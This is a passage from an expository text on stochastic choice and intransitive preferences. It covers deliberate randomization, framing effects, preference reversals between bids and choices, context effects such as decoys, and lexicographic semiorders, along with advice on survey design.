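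A respondent who chooses by tossing a coin would average 50 cyclic triples out of 200, but her true proportions are all one half, which puts them at the centre of the polytope. A respondent who is equally likely to hold each of the 120 rankings has the same proportions. A high count of cyclic triples may therefore mean only that a respondent's choices are highly variable.

The number of cyclic triples also depends on which choices break transitivity. Suppose someone ranks 102 options consistently except for one reversed pair. If the two reversed options are two places apart in the ranking, there is one cyclic triple. If they are the first and the last, there are 100, because every option in between forms a cycle with them.

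### Why preferences might change

Jim's adviser changes her ranking because her circumstances change, which is the easiest case to deal with. An analyst who recorded where she was teaching could fit all her choices with a single utility function that gives closer places higher utility. Other influences, such as mood or hunger, are harder to observe. Memory also affects preferences. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) describe a theory on which people often work out a preference when they choose, by recalling relevant experiences. Someone choosing between two restaurants might recall a good meal at one of them when asked on Monday, and a long wait there when asked on Tuesday.

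Preferences may also drift gradually. Rounds close together should then agree more than rounds far apart, as Spicer and colleagues found. With learning, answers would vary at first and then settle, like those of many participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. Drift and learning both violate the mixture model's assumption that each ranking has a constant probability. If a respondent ranks the options A, B, C for ten rounds and then C, B, A for another ten, her pooled proportions are all one half, so she looks indifferent or careless even though she had a clear preference in every round.

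### Randomizing on purpose

Some people vary their answers because they want to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose from ten pairs of lotteries, each shown three times, spaced far apart. Later they showed seven of the pairs three times in a row, after telling the students they would do so. A student's mood has little time to change between consecutive questions, so if changing preferences were the whole explanation, almost all the reversals should have disappeared.

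When the repetitions were spaced out, 90% of the students varied their choice in at least one pair of lotteries, and 71% did so when the repetitions were consecutive. Nearly all of this variation came from pairs in which neither lottery was obviously better. In one such pair, the first lottery offered a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, while the second offered equal chances of 16 or 94 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). Almost all the students who varied their answers to consecutive questions acknowledged it afterwards, and 79% said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

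The computer randomly selected only one choice for payment. A student who picked the first lottery twice and the second once therefore had a two in three chance of playing the first if the computer selected one of those three choices. Someone who maximizes expected utility gains nothing from this, because a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. Even so, 29% of the students paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide. For people who want a mixture, P(A,B) measures the mixture they want rather than how often they prefer A. A utility function can represent their preference only if it assigns the mixture a higher number than either lottery.

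Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that deliberate randomization was the main cause of the variation in their data. They rejected learning as an explanation because most students were still varying their answers late in the experiment. But the late questions were the announced repetitions, which may have prompted students to vary their answers, so they provide little evidence about whether preferences become stable in an ordinary survey.

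In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize but dispute that this explains most reversals. They point out that the expected values in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard pairs differed by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the easy pairs, so ordinary noise would also produce more reversals on the hard pairs. Noise could also explain reversals on consecutive questions if people evaluate the lotteries afresh each time.

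An experiment in Zurich tested the two explanations on 103 people, who chose four times from each of 37 pairs of lotteries, including many of intermediate difficulty. Reversals became more common as the estimated utilities of the two lotteries got closer. For each pair, participants also chose one of five urns, which gave the first lottery a probability of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anyone who had deliberately randomized over the four repetitions could now choose the same mixture, but the urns people chose did not match their earlier proportions. In a later experiment with 221 people, 165 never paid for a coin flip, and participants took the paid flip only 4.5% of the times it was available.

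Other experiments confirm that people randomize when explicitly given the chance, but the proposed explanations differ. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), people could either pay a small fee to select an option or have a computer pick one at random for free. Most people used the free option at least some of the time, though someone nearly indifferent between the options would do so just to save the money. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated Agranov and Ortoleva's main finding and linked the variation to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of their extreme outcomes. *Stable Randomization* (Agranov, Healy and Nielsen) presented the same choice 20 times simultaneously and found that a sizable fraction of people randomized in every type of task, even when one option was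 better by any reasonable standard. Hedging cannot justify sometimes choosing the worse option in such cases, so some deliberate randomization is a mistake.

Deliberate randomization probably accounts for only a small share of the reversals in surveys where repeated questions are spaced out and unannounced. Researchers who want to measure preferences between the options themselves have a good reason to keep using both practices.

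### What the proportions leave open

Even if the mixture model is correct, a researcher usually cannot tell from choice proportions which rankings a respondent held or how often. Three options have six possible rankings, whose probabilities add up to 1, so there are five unknowns and only three proportions. If all three proportions are one half, the respondent may have alternated between ABC and CBA, or between BAC and CAB, or held all six rankings equally often. With five options there are 119 unknowns and ten proportions. Jim's adviser is an exception because her proportions are exactly at the limit of the triangle inequality, so only her three actual rankings can have contributed, and only with equal weights.

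The proportions do determine each option's average position. If we add up P(A,B), P(A,C) and so on, we get the average number of options that A beats, whatever the underlying mixture. For Jim's adviser, this average is 1 for each of the three places. A utility function based on average positions would therefore rate them equally, although on any given day she has a clear favourite.

The significance tests also assume that every answer is an independent draw from the same mixture. If one of Tversky's students kept the same ranking throughout each weekly session, his 20 answers to a question would amount to only five independent draws. The standard error of a proportion near one half would then be 22 percentage points instead of 11.

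Independence also matters for cycles within a round. A respondent who keeps one ranking for a whole round and makes no errors cannot produce such a cycle, but most of the Illinois students produced many. The mixture model can accommodate these cycles only if the ranking can change from one question to the next. Birnbaum objects to this assumption and attributes variation within a block of questions to error. Both accounts can produce the same choice proportions, so to decide between them, researchers have to look at the combinations of answers a respondent gives within a round.

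## Question wording and answer format

Some respondents change their rankings because a survey describes the same options differently, which is called a framing effect. A respondent may answer consistently under each description but reverse her choices between two polls that use different ones. If a single poll mixes the descriptions, her answers can form a cycle.

### A cycle made by the questionnaire

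Suppose a disease threatens 600 people and a government can afford one of three programmes. Programme A saves 200 people for certain. B has a 1/2 chance of saving 400, and C has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, but otherwise they save nobody. Each programme saves 200 people on average. One respondent plays safe when the question is about lives saved, so she ranks the programmes A, B, C. When the question is about deaths she prefers to gamble, and ranks them C, B, A. A pollster asks her about each pair once:

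| Pair | Wording | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Lives saved | A |
| B or C | Lives saved | B |
| A or C | Deaths | C |

Her answers form a cycle, although either wording would have produced a ranking if the pollster had used it throughout.

Repeating the questionnaire does not reveal the wording problem, because the respondent gives the same three answers every time. P(A,B) and P(B,C) are therefore 1 and P(A,C) is 0, which makes the left side of the triangle inequality 2, the highest possible value. An analyst who ignored the wording would rule out both slips and changing rankings, and conclude that she has a cyclic preference.

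Suppose a respondent ranks the options in one order under one wording and in the reverse order under another. If the pollster tosses a coin to choose the wording of each question, the respondent's answers cannot be distinguished from coin tosses without a record of the wording. If the pollster tosses the coin once per round, the respondent's answers will still reverse when the wording changes between rounds, but no round will contain a cycle.

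### Lives saved and deaths

The example extends an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to choose between programmes like A and C, described by the number of people saved, and 72% chose the certain one. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one. Each student saw one version, so the experiment does not show which students would have changed their answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

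Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the first of the "Many Labs" projects, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its estimate for the disease problem was between 53% and 67% of the original effect. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, recruited through social media, and found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the Many Labs data. An effect of this size would occur if, for example, 65% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 35% under the other.

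The effect does not always appear. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a version about reopening after COVID restrictions in autumn 2020. Responses to the two wordings differed by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gaines compared this result with 11 other estimates from the same year, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, but none was as large as the original.

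Framing affects choices about money too. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people either a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 bet. They offered another 85 people a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing, and the second offered either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Participants had to choose between these two options before the game began. The overall probabilities were the same as in the single-stage version, yet 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money, so the difference was not limited to hypothetical questions.

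### Order and position

The order of questions can matter when one question changes how people think about the next. In a 1948 survey by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, Americans were much more willing to admit Communist reporters to the United States if they had just answered a question about American reporters in the Soviet Union. The first question drew attention to fairness between the two countries.

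Order seems to matter less for choices between gambles, judging by the experiments of Wilcox and of Spicer and colleagues. More broadly, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people and found that task order explained very little of the variation in results.

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) reports a small effect of position on the page. Students chose between every pair of Tversky's five gambles twice, with the positions swapped the second time. For one pair, 93 of 417 students changed their choice. Of these, 61 chose the gamble in second position both times, and 32 chose the one in first position both times. Without a position effect the two groups should have been about equal, so position may explain roughly a third of the reversals on that pair.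 A follow-up experiment with pie charts showed no consistent preference for either position.

Even a weak preference for one position can affect a respondent's answers when she has no strong preference between the options. Suppose she always clicks on the second option. If the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, her answers form a cycle. If the last pair appears as A–C instead, her answers fit the ranking C, B, A, which is just as spurious but much harder to notice.

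### Numbers and pictures

Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested whether the cyclic preferences Tversky found depended on his discs, which showed the chance of winning without a number. They presented each pair of gambles twice and used how often people reversed their choice to estimate the error rate for that pair. They then estimated how many people had a cyclic preference among gambles a, c and e.

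| Display | Participants | Estimated share with a cyclic preference |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 417 students | 5% |
| Numbers only, prizes 100 times as large | 327 students | 1% |
| Pie charts with percentages | 161 students | 1.8% |
| Pie charts with percentages | 139 people recruited online | 1.1% |
| Pie charts only | 160 students | 5.8% |
| Pie charts only | 201 people recruited online | 5.8% |

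The pie-chart comparisons are the most informative because each person was randomly assigned a display. Removing the percentages raised the estimated rate by four or five percentage points in both groups. The 5% in the first row fell to about 3% when Birnbaum and Gutierrez allowed for some students being more error-prone than others, so it is a weaker counterexample than it appears.

Some people may have been unable to see the difference between two similar slices. The slices for neighbouring gambles differ by only 15 degrees, whereas those for gambles a and e differ by 60. Someone who sees neighbouring slices as equal could produce Tversky's cycle even if she evaluates every gamble sensibly, given what she sees.

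A rival explanation is that people compare the gambles one attribute at a time. To test it, Birnbaum and Gutierrez added two pairs in which both gambles had the same chance of paying the larger of their two prizes, 5% in one pair and 95% in the other. Someone who compares attributes separately would ignore this shared chance and choose the same way in both pairs. Of the 37 students whose choices looked intransitive by Tversky's looser standard, 26 switched from the safer gamble to the riskier one when the chance rose, both times they saw the pairs. Misperception therefore seems the better explanation for most of this small group.

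### Choosing and pricing

A survey can also ask people to price or rate each option instead of choosing between two. These methods can produce opposite rankings, although in theory they should agree. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student considered two bets, each worth about 385 points on average. The long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The safe bet had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. He chose the safe bet all three times he was asked, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot and only 400 each time for the safe bet. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

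The respondent's choices imply a higher utility for the safe bet than for the long shot, while his bids imply the opposite. More repetitions would not have resolved this conflict, because he was consistent within each format.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found in three experiments that people who chose the safer bet often bid more for the long shot. They proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. They had found earlier that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depended more on the chance of winning. A survey that uses ratings may therefore get a different ranking from one that uses prices.

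Some people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these reversals came from poor incentives or confusing procedures. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to remove these causes, but the reversals persisted even when people played for real money. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer. Errors equally likely in both directions would not produce this imbalance.

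### Intransitivity or mispricing

Together, the student's bids and choices form a cycle. His bids imply that he prefers the long shot to 450 points and 450 points to the safe bet, but he chooses the safe bet over the long shot. We have only inferred the first two preferences, so to test them we would have to ask him to choose between 450 points and each bet.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, did this with other bets. They asked people to price a long shot and a safe bet, choose between them, and choose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. They then looked at reversals in which the cash happened to lie between the two prices. There are four possible combinations of choices:

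| Long shot or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

In the first row, the choices agree with the prices, so the choices themselves form a cycle. In the other rows, the choices fit a ranking, but at least one price contradicts a direct choice. Mispricing therefore accounts for 90% of the reversals, and in most of these people priced the long shot too high.

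Even the 10% may be too high, because the classification doesn't account for mistaken choices. Suppose everyone's only bias was to overprice the long shot, but they also made mistakes in 15% of their choices between a bet and cash. About 13% of the reversals would then fall in the first row, because a single mistake is enough to put them there.

"Overpriced" here means priced too high relative to the person's choices. Someone who trusted prices more than choices could say that people undervalue long shots when they choose. There is independent evidence that the prices given by the student in the transcript were wrong, because he bid 400 points for the safe bet, which could never pay more than 400 and might lose him 100.

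### Whether there is an underlying preference

Some psychologists conclude from effects like these that people have no preference until a question prompts them to construct one. The disease problem is weak evidence for this, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average. Many respondents may find them almost equally good, so even a small effect of wording is enough to change their answers. A researcher could measure this effect by increasing the number of people saved by the programme with the certain outcome. If a respondent chooses that programme under both wordings once it saves 250 people, the wording matters less to her than 50 extra lives, and she has a stable preference when the differences are larger. If she still changes her answer when it saves 500, she has much less of a preference.

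In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the format concealed a preference that practically everyone has. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss are together $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination. The first group's answers therefore don't show that people have no preference for more money over less.

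Respondents may also understand the two wordings differently. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, which would make the first programme better. The psychologist David Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly", and the gap shrank to 59% against 43%. But when Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated the test with about 98 people per group instead of 38, the framing effect remained strong, so this ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause.

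Other problems may be easier to misread. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, raise this possibility for a 1982 experiment on cancer treatments, which gave participants cumulative death rates. Of 100 surgery patients, 10 died during treatment, 32 within a year and 66 within five years. A reader who took these figures as separate groups would count 108 deaths.

A broader reply is that the two descriptions convey different information even when the numbers are equivalent, which Rachev and colleagues include among the main explanations of framing. An official who talks about the lives a programme will save may seem to be recommending it. A respondent who takes the hint is answering a different question, as in Davidson and Marschak's suggestion that a repeated question may not really be the same. This explanation is difficult to rule out, but if it is right, people should defend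 both answers when they see the versions side by side. Gaines quotes Kahneman recalling that public-health officials responded to their own inconsistency with "embarrassed silence". That is only an anecdote, but researchers could easily collect better evidence by showing respondents both versions at the end of a survey and asking whether they want to change either answer.

Framing effects probably have no single explanation. A respondent who changes her answer when the question is reworded may be nearly indifferent, may have misunderstood the question, or may really want different things under different descriptions. We cannot tell which from the change alone.

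### What a survey can do

The simplest precaution is to use one wording and one answer format for every pair. This prevents the questionnaire from creating cycles, but it also hides the framing effect. In the example with three programmes, respondents would rank A first in a survey about lives saved and C first in a survey about deaths. Each set of answers would fit a utility function perfectly, so an analyst who saw only one set could not tell that the other wording would change the ranking.

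Another option is to state both the lives saved and the deaths. Druckman proposed this in *Evaluating framing effects* (2001) as a baseline for measuring how far each wording shifts people's choices. The combined wording gives every respondent the same information, but it may not be neutral. When Gaines used a combined version, the certain programme was more popular than under either wording alone, whereas a neutral baseline should have fallen between them.

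Randomizing the wording keeps one description from biasing the average over many respondents, but it works less well for individuals. If the respondent in the example answers half her rounds under each wording, her pooled choices imply that all three programmes are equally good, which she never believes. Researchers who randomize should keep the wording fixed within each round, so that every round can still reveal a ranking. Unlike wording, position cannot be made neutral, so it is best to swap the two options when a pair comes up again. A habit of clicking on one side then shows up as reversals instead of a false preference.

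The survey should record the wording, format and position of every question. If some pairs appear under both wordings, the analyst can estimate how much the wording shifts each respondent's answers, or fit separate utilities for each wording. She can also check for cycles within each wording. If a cycle appears only when the wordings are combined, she need not conclude that the respondent's preferences are cyclic.

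## The other options on offer

Two polls with identically worded questions can produce different choices between A and B because one of them also lists C. This is a context effect, a change in the choice between two options caused by the other options shown with them. As with a framing effect, the answers within each poll can be consistent while the pooled answers form a cycle.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

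Context effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the simplest form of this principle, someone who chooses an option from a list will also choose it from any shorter list that contains it. A diner who picks fish when the menu offers fish, beef and pasta should also pick fish when it offers only fish and beef. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this form alongside transitivity, and fewer of their participants violated it in the last round than in the first.

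For choice proportions, the principle requires the odds between two options to be the same in every list that contains both. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) gives an example in which options a, b and c get 80%, 10% and 10% of choices. The odds of a against b are 8 to 1, so if c is removed, a must get 89%. The Bradley–Terry model has this property when it is extended to longer lists in the usual way, with each option's share proportional to exp(u).

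A respondent can violate independence without violating transitivity. Suppose she chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, then chooses B from the full list. Her choices from pairs fit a ranking, but she violates independence because she chose A over B when those were the only two options. A cycle among pairs violates transitivity but not independence, because no pair contains another pair. If a respondent with a cycle also chooses from all three options, she violates independence too, because whichever option she picks, she rejected it in one of the pairs.

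### Pooling answers from different lists

Suppose four flats have the same rent:

| Flat | Floor area | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | 10 minutes |
| B | 50 m² | 20 minutes |
| C | 60 m² | 30 minutes |
| D | 55 m² | 35 minutes |

D is worse than C in both respects but larger than A and B. When a respondent sees the flats in pairs, she chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 67% of the time. These proportions fit the ranking A, B, C and satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

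Now suppose the pollster shows A and C only in a list with D. The respondent chooses A 42% of the time, C 57% and D 1%. If the pollster drops the D choices and combines the rest with her answers about the other pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The left side of the triangle inequality is 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.78, so the pooled answers meet it. An analyst might conclude that her ranking keeps changing, like that of Jim's adviser, when only the list changed. The shift is plausible. The figures for A and C come from an experiment with television sets in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), although it compared different groups of people rather than one person's repeated answers.

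### Three context effects

Researchers have concentrated on three ways of adding an option to a pair, which differ in where the new option lies on two attributes. With flats A and C as the original pair, they look like this:

| Effect | Third flat | Position | Result | Can a random utility model produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 61 m², 31 minutes | Almost the same as C | A gains on C | Yes |
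| Attraction | 55 m², 35 minutes | Worse than C in both respects | C's share rises | No |
| Compromise | 80 m², 50 minutes | More extreme than C | C gains on A | Only if C's share does not rise |

The last column depends on regularity, the condition that adding an option to a list can never increase the share of an option already on it. *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (Natenzon, 2016) gives a one-line proof that random utility models satisfy this condition. A respondent chooses A from a list of A, B and C only when A's total utility is higher than that of both B and C. Whenever this is true, she would also choose A over B alone, so she must choose A from the pair at least as often as from the list. The proof works for any distribution of the noise, provided that the utilities and the noise do not depend on the list.

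In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its support from the option it resembles. Gérard Debreu anticipated the effect in 1960, and Tversky demonstrated it experimentally in 1972. Suppose a respondent chooses flat C 60% of the time, on days when she wants space, and flat A 40% of the time, on days when she wants a short journey. If we add a flat almost identical to C, and she splits her choices evenly between the two larger flats when she wants space, each of them gets 30% and A keeps its 40%. She now chooses A more often than C, which violates independence, although neither A's nor C's share has risen.

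A mixture of rankings can therefore produce the similarity effect. Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor Thurstone's model with independent noise of equal variance can, because in both the option with the higher average utility always gets the larger share. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) mentions a standard remedy, the nested logit model, which groups similar options and lets the random parts of their utilities be correlated within each group.

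The same shares could come from a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking, with 40% always preferring the short journey, 30% one of the larger flats, and 30% the other. A similarity effect in a poll therefore does not show that any individual violates independence. But if every individual satisfies regularity, their average shares must satisfy it too, so when two randomly assigned groups really differ in a way that violates regularity, some individuals must violate it.

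According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Luce had observed that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that data had not yet contradicted. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found a violation. They added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the original pair (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor), and the target's share went up.

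An experiment by Frederick and colleagues shows how large this attraction effect can be. They offered people a choice between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and 21% chose the riskier gamble. Another group could also choose a 28% chance of $30, which is worse than the riskier gamble. Only one person chose it, but the riskier gamble's share rose to 37%. No mixture of rankings can account for this increase. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) reproduces the attraction effect with a mixture in which some weights are negative, so the weights cannot be the probabilities of holding different preferences.

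The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) gives an example from his work with Tversky. People choosing between a cheap basic camera and a mid-range one split evenly. When another group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera, the mid-range one became the favourite.

*The physics of (ir)rational choice* treats this as a violation of regularity, while *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* represents it in a model that satisfies regularity. Both can be right because the name is used for two different results. If the mid-range camera's share rises above 50%, no random utility model fits. If the shares become 25% for the cheap camera, 45% for the mid-range one and 30% for the expensive one, a random utility model can fit, but only if a quarter of choices come from people who rank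 the expensive camera first and the mid-range one last, which is an odd ranking for someone weighing quality against price.

### Learning from the list

These effects look irrational if the respondent already knows everything relevant about the options. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that respondents often lack this knowledge and can infer some of it from the options listed. A shopper who knows nothing about cameras but has average tastes may reasonably choose the middle one because she assumes the shop's range reflects what people buy.

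They describe a 1997 study by Drazen Prelec and his co-authors that measured how much of the effect such inferences explain. Participants first said how their tastes compared with other people's. They then saw two or three products and estimated the quality of each relative to the whole market. The researchers used these answers to predict how much a third product should change each choice, and observed the actual choices a week later. The observed effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them. Ronayne and Brown have since proposed a model in which people infer the range of the market from the list and judge each option by its position in that range. This model produces all three effects.

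If this is right, the effect of a decoy should depend on whether it is informative. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the attraction effect appears in proportion to how well the decoy predicts which option will turn out better. A respondent who changes her answer for this reason has changed her beliefs about the options, but may still want the same things from them.

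### Cycles from pairs alone

A survey that shows only pairs avoids decoys, but people still see each option beside another, and even one option can affect what seems normal. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment on two job applicants, one with better grades and 10 programs written in an invented programming language, the other with worse grades and 70 programs. People who saw only one applicant offered more to the one with better grades, while people who saw both offered more to the experienced one. Estimates of how many programs a typical candidate had written also differed greatly depending on which applicant people saw. When the researchers gave these estimates to new participants, who each evaluated one applicant, the same reversal appeared, so beliefs about the normal range were enough to produce it.

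In *Transitivity in Context* (2015), Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie used this idea to design a set of options that should produce a cycle. They invented three attributes for sound systems, so that nobody could know what a good value was:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B cannot tell whether the difference between a harmonic range of 10 and one of 26 is large. Her best guess is that on each attribute one value is fairly good and the other fairly poor. If she cares about the three attributes equally, she should choose A over B, because A is better on sound depth and acoustic power. By the same reasoning, she should choose B over C, because B is better on harmonic range and acoustic power, and C over A, because C is better on harmonic range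 and sound depth.

Each pair also suggests a complete ranking of all three options. Compared with the values in A and B, C's sound depth stands out so much that the ranking is C, A, B. The pair B and C suggests A, B, C, and the pair A and C suggests B, C, A. Jim's adviser held the same three rankings on different days, but hers did not depend on which two places Jim offered. Here the pair offered determines the ranking, so a respondent could make every choice in the cycle 100% of the time. The mixture model does not allow this because its probabilities are fixed.

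The researchers tested the prediction in two experiments with repeated choices. A third of the participants individually violated the triangle inequality significantly when choosing between the sound systems, and more than half did in a second task where some attribute values were missing. Regenwetter and colleagues had found almost no such violations with ordinary gambles, so these results are much stronger evidence that individuals can make cyclic choices that a mixture of rankings cannot explain.

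Müller-Trede and his co-authors argue that these choices can be reasonable, since transitivity restricts a person's preferences given what she believes, and each pair supports different beliefs. The argument requires her to forget the options she saw earlier. After one round she has seen all three systems, and if she remembered them, she would judge every pair by the same ranges and her choices should fit a single ranking. The defence therefore becomes less convincing as a survey goes on. But forgetting would do her little harm in this case, because the systems are almost equally good if we score each attribute from 0 for the lowest of the three values to 1 for the highest. The totals are 1.29 for A, 1.30 for B and 1.38 for C.

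The effect is also strongest with invented attributes, because people who already know what rents or salaries are normal have less to learn from a pair of options. A researcher asking about unfamiliar options can show the full set, or the typical range of each attribute, before the first question. If cycles of this kind come from inference, this preview should remove most of them, but a respondent with a settled circular preference would still choose in a circle.

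### How robust the effects are

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe every option with numbers. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies to find out whether it survives in more realistic choices:

| How people learned about the options | Studies | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus pictures or descriptions | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 27 | 0 |

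In the remaining comparison, a wheel with a shaded area replaced the percentages in the gambles above, and the decoy moved the riskier gamble's share only from 34% to 35%. The researchers also repeated five earlier experiments that had found attraction effects with realistic options, and none of the effects reappeared. One of those experiments came from *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013), which had found all three context effects within a single perceptual judgement task.

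Nineteen of the studies used things like drinks, hotel rooms and jelly beans. In these studies, the target's share fell by an average of about 6 percentage points when the decoy appeared, and an average of about 6% of people chose the decoy. The competitor's share hardly changed. A random utility model would predict this if the people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the similar target. Results varied between studies, and some studies had fewer than a hundred participants, so they could have missed modest effects in either direction.

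Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). They tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 types of product, and got 11 reliable effects, fewer than would be expected if the effect were as general as its reputation suggests. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

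Later work has looked for the conditions that matter to the attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) responded to the doubts by distinguishing visual attributes that differ in quantity from those that differ in kind. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found the effect in a large set of real wine purchases in Britain. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and did so more strongly when a wine beat more of its rivals. Because the wines were not randomly assigned to lists, it is harder than in an experiment to separate the influence of the decoys from the appeal of a bargain.

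The effect varies widely in strength between people. In the wine data, it was much weaker among frequent buyers than occasional ones, which fits the idea that people rely on the list when they know little about the options. A single correction for context, estimated from a whole sample, would therefore be wrong for many respondents. To estimate the effect for one person, a researcher has to show that person some pairs both alone and within longer lists, and then either fit utilities that depend on the list or keep the two sets of answers separate.

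The layout of the page also affects choices. A review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth concludes that context effects can disappear or reverse depending on how the options are arranged, how concrete their attributes are and how long people deliberate. *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* cites a 2018 experiment by Cataldo and Cohen in which the strength and even direction of some effects depended on whether a table encouraged people to assess one option at a time or compare the options attribute by attribute.

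## Comparing options one attribute at a time

A respondent can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A even if she makes no mistakes, never changes her mind, and sees every question in the same form. This can happen when she compares the options one attribute at a time and treats small differences differently from large ones. No utility function fits these choices, even if she repeats them exactly in every round.

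### Ignoring small differences

Tversky predicted his students' cycles from a rule of this kind, the lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because one attribute takes priority, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and a semiorder because differences below some threshold do not count. His example is an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. She hires the applicant with the higher score if two applicants differ by more than three points, and the more experienced one otherwise.

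The rule is easiest to follow on the version of Tversky's gambles that Regenwetter and colleagues updated to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Suppose a respondent cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of up to 2/24, or about 8 percentage points. When two gambles are one or two places apart on the list, she takes the larger prize, so she chooses a over b and b over d. When they are three or four places apart, she takes the better chance, so she chooses d over a, which completes a cycle. Across all ten pairs, each gamble beats two others and loses to two, as in the majority choices of Tversky's first student.

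The number of cycles depends on her threshold:

| Differences in chance that she ignores | Pairs she decides by chance | Cyclic triples out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All ten | 0 |
| 1/24 | Six | 3 |
| Up to 2/24 | Three | 5 |
| Up to 3/24 | Only a and e | 3 |
| Up to 4/24 | None | 0 |

If a respondent's threshold is smaller than every difference in the survey, or larger than all of them, she decides every pair by the same attribute and her choices fit a ranking. The same person can therefore look consistent in one survey and cyclic in another. Tversky tested this with another 36 students, who chose from three sets of gambles. With his original set, 13 usually took the larger prize from neighbouring pairs but the better chance from the extreme pair. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, 6 did. When he kept the original chances but cut the gaps between the prizes from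 25 cents to about 10, 8 did.

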